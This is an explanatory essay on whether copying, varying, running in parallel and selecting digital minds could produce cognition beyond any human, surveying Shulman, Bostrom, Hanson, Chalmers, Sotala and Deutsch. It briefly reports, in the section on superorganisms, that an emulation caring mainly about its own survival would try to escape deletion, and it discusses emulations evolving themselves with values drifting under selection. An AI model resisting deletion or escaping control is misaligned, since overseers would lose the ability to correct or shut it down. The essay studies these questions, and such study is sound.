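# Whether digital minds could be copied and selected to produce superhuman cognition

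## What copying and selecting digital minds means

A digital mind is a mind, or a system that does a mind's cognitive work, running as software on a computer. Whoever holds the file can copy it exactly, which nobody can do with a living brain. They can also change the copies, run a thousand at once and delete those that do badly. Since the 1970s, writers on computing, economics and philosophy have explored what would happen if people did this with minds about as capable as human ones. One question is whether repeating the process many times would produce thinking that no human could match.

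### Brain emulations and AI systems

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, divides digital minds into two kinds by origin. Uploads, also called brain emulations, would be human minds moved into a computer. AI systems are built by engineers on the principles of computer science and may have little in common with human psychology.

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes making one by scanning the brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. The paper distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causal steps at some suitable level of detail, from simulation in the ordinary sense, which only needs to produce the right outward results.

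Emulating a brain requires a record of its small parts and of the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, but it doesn't require understanding how the whole brain produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the job to porting a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands its language. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and a team that did so in this way might have very little idea how to improve it.

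AI systems, by contrast, already exist. A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, set during training, and a program that uses those numbers to turn inputs into outputs. Copying the file loses nothing, and a company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it at once. Today's models do some of a mind's cognitive work, which is enough to meet the definition, though people disagree about whether these models have minds in any fuller sense.

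Either way, copying a digital mind is very different from human reproduction. Sotala points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and costs American parents between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over the first 18 years. A copy of a digital mind costs the hardware it runs on, and it starts with everything its predecessors had learned. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) calls such a copy "fully-fledged".

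### Copying, varying, running in parallel, selecting

Discussions of the subject often run together four operations that do quite different things.

Copying a digital mind means loading a snapshot, or saved state, of the mind into another machine. The copy has the same memories, skills and faults that the original had at the time of the snapshot. Copying increases the number of minds with those skills but doesn't make any of them more capable.

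Varying a digital mind means altering a copy, or training it differently, so that its abilities differ from the original's. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, gives the example of adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or making the neurons there more or less excitable. An experimenter could try this far more easily on an emulation than on a living brain. Sotala's examples include software equivalents of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic engineering. The changed copy is a variant, and it may be worse than the original.

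Running digital minds in parallel means that many copies or variants work at the same time. This increases the number of problems they can attempt and the hours of work they can do per day. AI programs may be able to share what they learn more easily than brain emulations can. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program pooling their databases every so often, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. That requires a shared format for memories, which Bostrom doubts the first brain emulations would have.

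Selecting means testing the copies or variants, keeping the best as the template for the next round, and dropping the rest. Sotala, crediting a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, describes a complete cycle in which a digital mind makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself with various modifications, tests each intensively over a long period, and deletes those whose modifications are harmful or neutral.

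Any of the four can happen without the others. The company with the popular AI model can copy it and run the copies in parallel without selecting among them. Hanson's imagined economy of uploads has copying, parallel running and strong selection, but little variation, because Hanson assumes that people still understand brains too poorly to change them much. Suppose one uploaded contract lawyer is willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn a modest living. Her copies then enter the market until wages fall to the lowest she will accept, and they soon make up a large share of contract lawyers. The market has selected a lawyer who is capable and will work for very little, but it has not produced one better than the best lawyer who was scanned.

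### Why identical copies give selection nothing to work on

It is tempting to think that a thousand copies of a brilliant mathematician must include one who is more brilliant still. They need not, and a little notation shows why. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its state *x* at time *t*, the inputs *I* that reach it and the outputs *O* that it produces:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

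The rule *f* turns the present state and input into the next state, and *g* turns the state into behaviour. Exact copies share *f*, *g* and the starting state *x*(0). If they also receive the same inputs, and *f* involves no chance, they will go through the same states and behave identically for as long as they run. If a thousand such copies of the mathematician work on the same unsolved problem in identical virtual offices, they will all write the same pages, with the same mistakes. Selecting the best of them therefore gives no better result than running one copy.

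Selecting among copies requires something to make them differ. Different inputs will do this, such as giving one copy a hint and another a different book. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect emulations to diverge through noise or chaos. They note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, in which case tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Many AI language models draw each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same file can answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next. Finally, someone can deliberately alter the starting state or the rule itself.

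For selection to improve the template, though, the difference also has to last. Suppose noise sends the thousand mathematicians down different paths and twelve of them solve the problem. The solution is useful, but if the twelve were merely lucky, about twelve of a thousand new copies of one of them will solve a fresh problem of the same difficulty. Now suppose each copy had a different alteration, and one alteration makes its owner better at problem after problem. Copies of that variant inherit the alteration, so the next round starts from a better template. Learning is an intermediate case, since a copy that picks up a useful method while working on its proof will pass on the method but not the luck that led to it.

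Picking the best answer is much easier than picking the best mind, but only picking the best mind can produce gains that build from one round of selection to the next.

### Three ways to be superhuman

Much of the disagreement over whether copying and selecting digital minds would produce "superhuman cognition" comes from people meaning different things by the phrase. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, splits the idea into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises as follows.

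A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, which are limited by more than slowness. Its advantage need not involve speed, although *Quality superintelligence*, the Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, requires such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

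*Superintelligence 5* uses the example of an internet search to show that speed and numbers have different effects. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Neither would help if the task were to grasp an idea too difficult for any of them.

Faster hardware gives the speed form of superhuman cognition, and running copies in parallel gives the collective form, with unusual harmony if the copies share their goals. The quality form is harder to produce because it needs minds that improve on their human or human-level template. That requires either somebody who knows how to design such minds or a process of variation and selection that finds them without much understanding of how they work.

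Bostrom has defined superintelligence in different ways. His 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book counts a group if its overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything existing now. A well-run organisation of a million copied scientists might meet the later definition but not the earlier one, so two people could agree on all the facts about it and still disagree about whether it was superhuman.

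Bostrom argues that each of the three forms could eventually lead to the others, since a large or fast enough group of researchers could work out how to build better minds. In the book's terms, the forms have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach". If Bostrom is right, then even if copying itself brings only speed and numbers, the copies might go on to invent better minds.

### Performance and consciousness

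All of this concerns what a digital mind can do, and most of it doesn't require a theory of consciousness, just as an examiner can mark a proof without knowing what its author felt. This approach has a long precedent. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with another rather than try to define the words. Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence has experiences. Hanson grants that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but answers that it must at least act as if it does, because it acts like the original brain.

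Cognition here covers more than exam performance. Bostrom's 2009 essay counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as part of intelligence, and Sotala adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On either view, a test for picking the best copy would have to measure a broad range of abilities.

Consciousness matters to the ethics of making and deleting digital minds, but it matters less to whether they can be built. Objections to emulation that sound alike may concern either question. The philosopher John Searle has argued that replacing a brain with artificial parts, piece by piece, would gradually remove conscious experience. Even if he is right, an emulation could still work perfectly well as a mathematician. The physicist Richard Jones, whose view *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports, argues that emulation is infeasible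 because it would have to model the brain down to its molecules.

### Where the idea came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving minds out of brains back to the scientist J. D. Bernal in 1929. The modern discussion owes more to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also guessed that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine with only human intelligence would be pointless, since having children is an easier way to make human brains.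 Good replied that the machine could be made ultraintelligent for perhaps double the cost. Another reply is that the machine could be copied, and a second one would need only hardware.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with software, about a hundred neurons at a time. The patient would end up as a program that a machine could read out, alter, speed up, store on tape and duplicate, even a thousand times. Moravec's later essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) added that two copies are one person until they run, then become two as their experiences diverge.

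Hanson's 1994 article worked out the economics of uploads and came close to describing the full cycle of variation and selection. Hanson pointed out that investors could combine crude modification of uploads with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points". Hanson expected investors to shape the uploads' values, above all their willingness to work, but did not recommend trying it. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, covered the engineering and left the social and philosophical questions for later.

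### Three positions

Some writers, including Shulman, hold that people or digital minds could repeatedly copy, vary, test and select digital minds until some think better than any human. Others accept that digital minds could be fast and very numerous, but doubt that tinkering and selection would make any one of them a deeper thinker than the best human. Others deny that a human mind can become software, either in principle or at a realistic cost. If they are right, people could not be copied, but what selection could do with AI systems would remain an open question.

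## The case that copying and selection would yield minds beyond any human

The idea that copying and selection could take digital minds past the best human owes a lot to Carl Shulman, who in 2010 was a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumes that working brain emulations exist and asks what people could gain by copying and deleting them freely. He describes gains from reusing good snapshots of emulations, running mass experiments in education and changing the emulated brain itself.

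### Reusing a mind at its best

People get less done when they are tired, distracted or bored, and nothing done while they are asleep. The operator of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals, find the snapshot from which it works best, and start a copy from that snapshot for each short job. Once the copy had finished, the operator would delete it and use the computing power to run a fresh copy for the next job.

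Longer jobs need another step, because a worker who spends three days reading up on a subject won't be at her peak on the third evening. Shulman proposes letting one copy learn the material, taking a new snapshot of it, and dividing the rest of the job into short pieces for copies of that snapshot. For example, an emulated lawyer might read a long case file and then sleep. The next morning, her employer could save her state and start forty copies, each of which would draft one section of the brief while rested and with the file fresh in mind.

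Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour, but he expects it to act like a "one-time flat multiplier". Once every copy starts from the lawyer's best morning, searching for a better one soon yields little. Her employer gets far more legal work out of each computer, but only arguments that she could have thought of herself on a good day.

### Training many copies and keeping the best

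Shulman expects more from improving emulations' "human capital", the economist's term for skill and knowledge. An experimenter would teach thousands or millions of copies of one snapshot in different ways, test them, and build the next generation from the best.

Copies of a digital mind start out identical, so any later differences between them come from the teaching or from chance. Schools can't compare teaching methods this way, because pupils differ before the first lesson, and a pupil who has sat through a bad course can't go back and take a good one instead. Each generation of copies also begins with everything that the best of the previous generation learned.

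This is why Shulman treats the gains as cumulative. Reusing good snapshots might quadruple output, but only once. A training programme that added 10 per cent per round would overtake that gain after fifteen rounds (1.1¹⁵ is about 4.2) and would raise output more than seventeenfold after thirty. These figures are illustrative, as Shulman offers no estimate of the gain per round.

They also assume that the gains don't shrink, though in education there is some reason to think they would. A teacher once suggested to the philosopher David Chalmers that the reasoning behind Good's intelligence explosion also implies a "teaching explosion", in which people train a superteacher, who trains an even better one, and so on. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, doubts that this would work, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching,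 and the brain's limited capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable.

Shulman's copies would face the same limits as long as only training changed them. After a hundred generations, the lawyer might be better educated than anyone in history and know medicine and physics as well as law, but she would still have her original working memory. Whether that counts as thinking beyond any human is debatable, since some discoveries may need one person who has mastered twenty fields, and nobody alive has had time to do that.

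Training also requires an emulation that can learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo sceptical of the usefulness of emulations, notes that most demonstrations of brain emulation so far use fixed connection strengths between neurons. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories, so it couldn't learn from training.

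### Altering the emulated brain

An experimenter would have to alter an emulation to take it past the limits of the original brain. Sotala, drawing on Shulman, lists software equivalents of drugs, surgery and genetic engineering. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive.

With a living patient, odds like that would rule out the operation. With an emulation, the original snapshot is safe on a disk however badly the altered copies turn out, so an experimenter can afford 999 failures in search of one success. Shulman regards the freedom to delete the failures and reuse their computing power as essential, since otherwise the experiments would fill the available machines with damaged minds. (What such an experiment would do to the damaged minds is a serious ethical question.)

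The neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) proposes much the same approach. He suggests modifying a mind gradually and tentatively to find ways to change its capabilities, and even its reward functions, while keeping behaviour that helps it survive.

Trial and error of this kind matters to the argument because nobody knows how to design a better brain. The engineer Igor Aleksander has objected that building something more intelligent than a human would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers replies that we could first copy a brain by brute force, with little theory, and come to understand it "once one can experiment easily with the emulation". That seems right, since farmers improved their crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. So ignorance needn't stop the search, but Chalmers's reply leaves open how many useful alterations there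 are to find.

Shulman's claims are fairly modest. He writes of enhanced productivity but doesn't say how far it might go. The stronger conclusion, that selection would produce minds beyond any human, follows more easily if the experimenter chooses the first template well. A programme starting with an average person would have to climb through the rest of the human range before it surpassed everyone, whereas one starting with a scan of one of the world's best mathematicians would begin near the top and might need only a single lasting improvement.

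### Why competition would favour superorganisms

All these methods involve deleting enormous numbers of copies, and an emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman therefore expects the methods to work best for what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, like the cells of a body or the workers in an ant colony. The economic argument depends on copies consenting to their own deletion, whatever their reasons.

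Shulman's argument that such groups would take over begins with Hanson's prediction that copying would drive wages down. Shulman expects wages to fall, and hardware rents to rise, until an emulation earns just enough to keep itself running. Small differences in productivity would then determine which emulations can afford to keep running. If an ordinary emulation earns a dollar an hour and spends all of it on hardware, a superorganism whose members earn $1.10 an hour from the same hardware can outbid it by offering $1.05.

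Superorganisms could also fund research more easily. Whoever runs experiments on millions of copies needs to earn back the cost. An improved emulation that copied itself as often as it could would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence, and most of the benefit would go to its customers. Pirates would also have a stronger motive to steal it than any software today, because emulated labour would make up so much of what businesses spend. A superorganism could avoid both problems, since members with the same stable values could agree to limit their numbers, keep their earnings high and spend the profits on the next round of experiments, without courts to enforce the agreement.

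A government could forbid all this within its borders, but Shulman thinks doing so would put it at a severe disadvantage. An economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could quickly pull ahead of one that didn't. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of global governance prevented it. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful species and organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones.

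The economic argument explains why somebody would keep running the experiments, but it does little to show that the experiments would succeed. Superorganisms could outcompete their rivals through well-chosen snapshots alone, producing a very efficient economy of minds no cleverer than the people they came from. Selection also does not strictly need superorganisms, because a company developing AI systems can discard unsuccessful versions without their consent.

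### What else software makes possible

Sotala includes Shulman's experiments in a wider survey of the advantages that digital minds might have over people. The survey covers advantages from hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, as well as human handicaps that a digital mind could avoid.

The hardware advantages are the least speculative. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster gains more than a month of work each year. Sotala also suggests that more parallel computing power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind pursue more trains of thought at once and take more into account when deciding. He cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. These correlations suggest that capacity affects the quality of thought as well as its speed, though they don't show that adding neurons to a finished brain would help.

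Better algorithms might contribute more than better hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve one benchmark problem in production planning fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster machines accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. An AI system that found a better version of one of its own algorithms could install it. This would be much harder for an emulation, because the brain's algorithms aren't written down.

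Sotala's most striking example of a new kind of ability comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light without working it out. A mind with a codic cortex would see just as directly that two differently written programs compute the same thing. Human programmers can work this out by reasoning, but with long programs they are slow and often wrong. The example gives a fairly concrete picture of how a mind could be better than ours and not just faster.

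The handicaps on Sotala's list are mostly faults of reasoning. When people are asked how much a company will grow over five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. An emulation might edit out habits like this one, and an AI system might never have them. Minds whose skills came in separable modules could also co-operate by sharing those modules, so that only one mind would have to learn each skill.

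Sotala cautions that most of these advantages, apart from faster hardware and copying, assume that minds are easy to understand and modify. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that the behaviour of a whole mind may not be derivable from the behaviour of its parts, in which case nobody could predict what a change would do. Sotala accepts that this would slow improvement. He adds that it would still be possible to explore related designs systematically by making variants and seeing which ones work, so selection would be most useful if minds turned out to be impossible to understand.

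### Emulations that evolve themselves

Some proponents suggest that the emulations run the process themselves, using an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm makes many random variants of a design, scores them, breeds the next batch from the highest scorers and repeats. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good solution but don't know how to derive one. Here the design would be the emulation's own brain, and the score would measure something like general intelligence.

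The first rounds would be wasteful because they would rely on random changes to the brain, and the average random change makes it worse. Proponents expect that as the emulations became more capable, they would eventually understand their own workings well enough to choose improvements deliberately, and progress would then depend more on design than on luck. A more cautious variant of the plan stops much earlier, because selecting for intelligence may change what the emulations value. It would use selection to make minds only somewhat cleverer than people, and then set them to work on safer ways of building something better.

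Testing would limit the speed of selection, because a variant has to work on hard problems to show whether it is better at them, and hard problems take time. The 2026 memo estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed. At that rate, a test lasting one year of the emulation's own time would take about ten weeks, and a hundred successive rounds would take about twenty years. Testing more variants in parallel would let each round cover more of them, but the round would take just as long. Proponents who imagine rapid progress within days are assuming either much faster emulations or a much quicker test of ability.

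Shulman had earlier described a more direct route from emulation to rapid progress. His 2008 blog post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* considers a billion-dollar emulation project that employs thousands of scientists and engineers of widely varying quality. Once its emulations ran fast enough, the project could scan its own engineers and put sped-up copies of them to work on the next improvements. This route depends on having many more hours of good engineering and on those hours producing further progress, but it does not require breeding cleverer engineers.

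### Which methods can be extended

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He treats speed separately, so a mind that merely runs faster doesn't qualify as AI+. He argues that people will get from AI to AI+ if the method that produced the AI is "extendible", meaning that they can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

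Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex wouldn't make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Improving an emulation brings it closer to the original brain, and a perfect emulation of a person is as intelligent as that person. Chalmers concludes that emulation "on its own" is not clearly a path to AI+, his term for AI more intelligent than any human. But he thinks it could speed up the search for one, because emulated researchers could work quickly and in large numbers, experimenters could modify the emulations, and studying them could teach people how thinking works.

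By contrast, Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible. Programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. This doesn't really conflict with Shulman's view. In his scheme, emulation supplies the starting point, and the improvement comes from variation and selection, which is a form of artificial evolution. He never claims that more accurate emulation would yield cleverer minds. The disagreement that matters is over whether this kind of evolution would work on emulated human brains.

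Chalmers draws some support from evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ought to manage something similar much faster. Shulman and Bostrom object that intelligent life might arise only by extraordinary luck, on one planet among a vast number, and its inhabitants would still see that evolution had produced intelligence there. Chalmers later agreed that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role. The objection has less force against a programme that starts from a human brain, since whatever luck it took to reach human intelligence has already happened, though going further might need more.

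A search by small steps can also get stuck. If human brains are at a local maximum, every small change makes them worse, even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one of them probably improves it. He adds that designers can also make larger changes to reach a promising design. But they need some idea of which design to aim for, so this option helps AI engineers more than experimenters altering a brain they barely understand.

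Diminishing returns worry Chalmers more. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that keep halving like this compound to only about 21 per cent, however many rounds there are. That would rule out AI++ but not AI+, because a mind 21 per cent better than the best human is still better than any human. Chalmers admits that percentages of intelligence mean little without an agreed way of measuring it. Copying and selection could thus produce superhuman minds and still fall well short of the runaway growth some advocates expect.

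The argument can also be made for AI systems, without brain emulation, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has done. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) imagines companies staffed entirely by AI systems that can do any job a human can. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Patel credits the writer Gwern Branwen with the observation that successful companies today can't reproduce, because nobody can duplicate their people or the culture those people share. An AI company could duplicate both, so markets could select among companies much as nature selects among organisms. Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that this roughly describes what will happen. He also says that these advantages have nothing to do with "raw IQ", so his version supports a superhuman organisation more than a superhuman mind.

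### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for minds beyond any human rests on five premises, and its opponents reject different ones.

1. People will be able to make digital minds of about human ability and run many copies of them. Chalmers lists the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose among those who deny that an ordinary computer could ever match human thought. John Searle and Ned Block can accept the premise, because they deny only that a machine which behaves intelligently must have a mind.

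2. Training or alteration will make some copies lastingly better than their template. Hanson's picture of an upload economy assumes that people can't yet do much of this. The 2026 memo notes that minor biochemical changes already alter personality and cognition, and argues that making someone substantially smarter would be a far larger intervention, with effects that would be very hard to interpret.

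3. Tests will pick out the better copies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. He does concede that one ability, such as programming, might improve without bringing others along with it.

4. The gains will add up, over enough rounds, to more than the best human can do. Anyone who thinks that human brains are at a local maximum must deny this. The computer scientist Drew McDermott allows that machines could exceed human intelligence, but argues that no method can be extended without limit and sees little reason to believe in minds vastly above ours.

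5. Somebody will be able and willing to run the process for long enough. The memo disputes this for emulations. It puts the cost of running one at 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and expects purpose-built AI to be both cheaper and easier to improve. Chalmers thinks the likeliest obstacle of all is that people, or the machines themselves, will decide not to go on.

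## The view that copies add speed and numbers but not deeper thought

The fullest account of a society of copied minds, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), has hardly any superhuman thinkers in it. The book supposes that brain emulations become cheap within perhaps a century, while people still understand brains too poorly to reorganise them "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Hanson also expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability by then. That forecast now looks wrong, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the book's reasoning about copied human minds doesn't depend on that forecast, and it makes a good case that copying would give us faster and more numerous versions of the minds we already have.

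### An economy of the ablest thousand

Hanson's scenario includes plenty of selection. An employer who can copy her best programmer without limit has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Compared with people today, their members would be about as select as billionaires, heads of state or Olympic gold medallists. They would typically run at a thousand times human speed. Copies called "spurs", which start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, would do most of the work.

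Hanson expects employers to select among trainees too, and to want large differences between trainees but small ones between workers. This makes sense if a firm trains many copies and then duplicates the best. His scenario is close to Shulman's programme of mass education, but its workers remain recognisably human.

Ageing is one obstacle to going further. Hanson thinks that brains, like other complex systems, grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that after a few centuries of experience an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. If so, building each generation of students on the best of the last would eventually stop working, because the new copies inherit their predecessor's age along with its knowledge. Thirty rounds of ten-year courses would produce a template with three hundred years of experience, which is about the age at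 which Hanson expects a mind to become uncompetitive. The experimenter could return to a younger snapshot, but it would lack what the later ones had learned.

### Why cleverer minds might change little

*A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reprints a Reddit exchange in which a reader asked Hanson whether the limits of human intellect would still hold back science in a world of emulations. He replied that emulations would eventually raise their own intelligence, but added, "I'm not sure that will make much difference." His book gives economic reasons for this view.

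Factories today can make as much machinery as they contain in about one to three months, but a skilled worker takes decades to raise and train. This is partly why the world economy takes about fifteen years to double. Hanson estimates that if factories could make workers, in the form of emulations, as fast as they make machines, the economy might double every few weeks. Nearly all of that growth would come from adding workers and equipment, so new ideas would matter less to emulations than to us. He also argues that running emulations faster than humans would add little to growth.

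In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson also says that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. Suppose, for illustration, that basic research accounts for a tenth of economic growth. A new kind of mind that doubled the pace of basic research would then raise the growth rate by only a tenth. To double the growth rate, it would have to make basic research go eleven times as fast.

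Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast with Richard Hanania (2023), Hanson argues that firms are already superintelligences of a sort, and that they improve slowly. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded a company that aims to automate all work. According to Patel, in an interview excerpted in *The concept of superintelligence just isn't that useful* (2025), they hold that faster growth across the whole economy matters more than the IQ of the smartest AI.

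Hanson's generalisations are less secure than they sound. One of Muehlhauser's readers said the works Hanson cites support them much less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The generalisations also describe what clever humans have contributed, which may be a poor guide to what a mind outside the human range could do. And they concern how much superhuman minds would affect the economy, so they don't establish whether selection could produce a mind with deeper mathematical insight than a human mathematician has.

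The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, also challenges the assumption that brains would stay mysterious. He points out that brain research is slow today because opening up a living brain is difficult and usually unethical. Like Shulman, he expects experiments on copies to remove both obstacles. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that the brain's parts and habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start over. For instance, a wandering mind loses time on its task but notices problems that a more focused one would miss. A reader replied that even a small improvement would be profitable. An emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry, and its designers could live on the licence fees. That would bring a lot of money into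 brain research, though at first the research might only make emulations cheaper to run, without deepening their thought.

Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that the era of emulations might be over in a year or two, after which something else may happen, "I know not what". A typical emulation, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience one or two thousand years in that time. So he predicts that copying would transform the economy well before anyone built a deeper mind, though his prediction allows for someone building one later.

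### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Shulman's superorganisms would keep their members loyal by making only brief copies of a trusted template and deleting each before its aims could drift. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that a group run this way would innovate much less. Copies that stay in their jobs adapt to them in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. Suppose one copy of an emulated lawyer has spent ten years on patents and another ten years on divorces. If the superorganism adopts whichever copy does best on average across all its legal work, it will lose patent cases to any rival that kept a patent specialist.

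Improvements may also fail to add up if copies are hard to merge. A plant breeder can cross two plants with different good traits and hope to get both in the offspring. But someone who has two well-taught copies of a brain and no way to combine them has to choose one and lose what the other learned.

Hanson suspects that extreme loyalty would also have a drawback. Genes and culture have shaped human minds for loyal teamwork for a very long time, so pushing them further in that direction would probably make them worse at something else, perhaps by reducing mental agility.

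Hanson thinks contracts, property rights and trade could also provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. A group of copies would need property rights anyway, to stop outsiders from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying the same rules inside the group would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained emulation might fill all the jobs in some range, and that these copies would find it easier to agree, but he sees no reason for such agreement to extend to much larger groups.

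This is a good reply to the prediction that superorganisms would take over, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of selection, because a firm that relied on contracts could run the same experiments with copies that had agreed to them. The point about merging is more serious, although it applies mainly to brains, since AI programs may be able to pool what they learn.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

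Hanson leaves room for deeper minds in the long run, but the physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no deeper kind of mind. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted at length in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he claims that people can understand anything that can be understood. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he explained his reasoning in two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

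The hardware part starts from a basic result in computer science. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, using only a few simple operations. A person with a pencil can perform those operations, so brains are universal too. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise. If a machine thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He argues similarly that any special organ some minds might have for, say, mathematical insight could only be another computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain, and that an artificial device could send the same signals.

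Being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to think of it, so Deutsch's argument also has a software part. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. He calls a mind that can do this on any subject a "universal explainer", and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person". He thinks the claim that some truths are open only to superhuman minds implies that the world can't be explained, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural.

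On this view, testing copies might even make them worse thinkers. Deutsch believes that our ancestors had brains capable of innovation for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. A superorganism bred for obedience would have much in common with those static societies. Deutsch grants that larger populations speed up progress, but thinks they have never been the main factor, citing ancient Athens. He argues that a thinking program, like a child, has no fixed standard of success, and that training it towards one would stunt it. He concluded that programmers seeking general intelligence would have to stop training programs towards testable goals. As practical advice, this looks worse now that AI systems trained largely in that way have become far more general than the chess programs he used as his example, though he could reply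 that they still don't create explanations.

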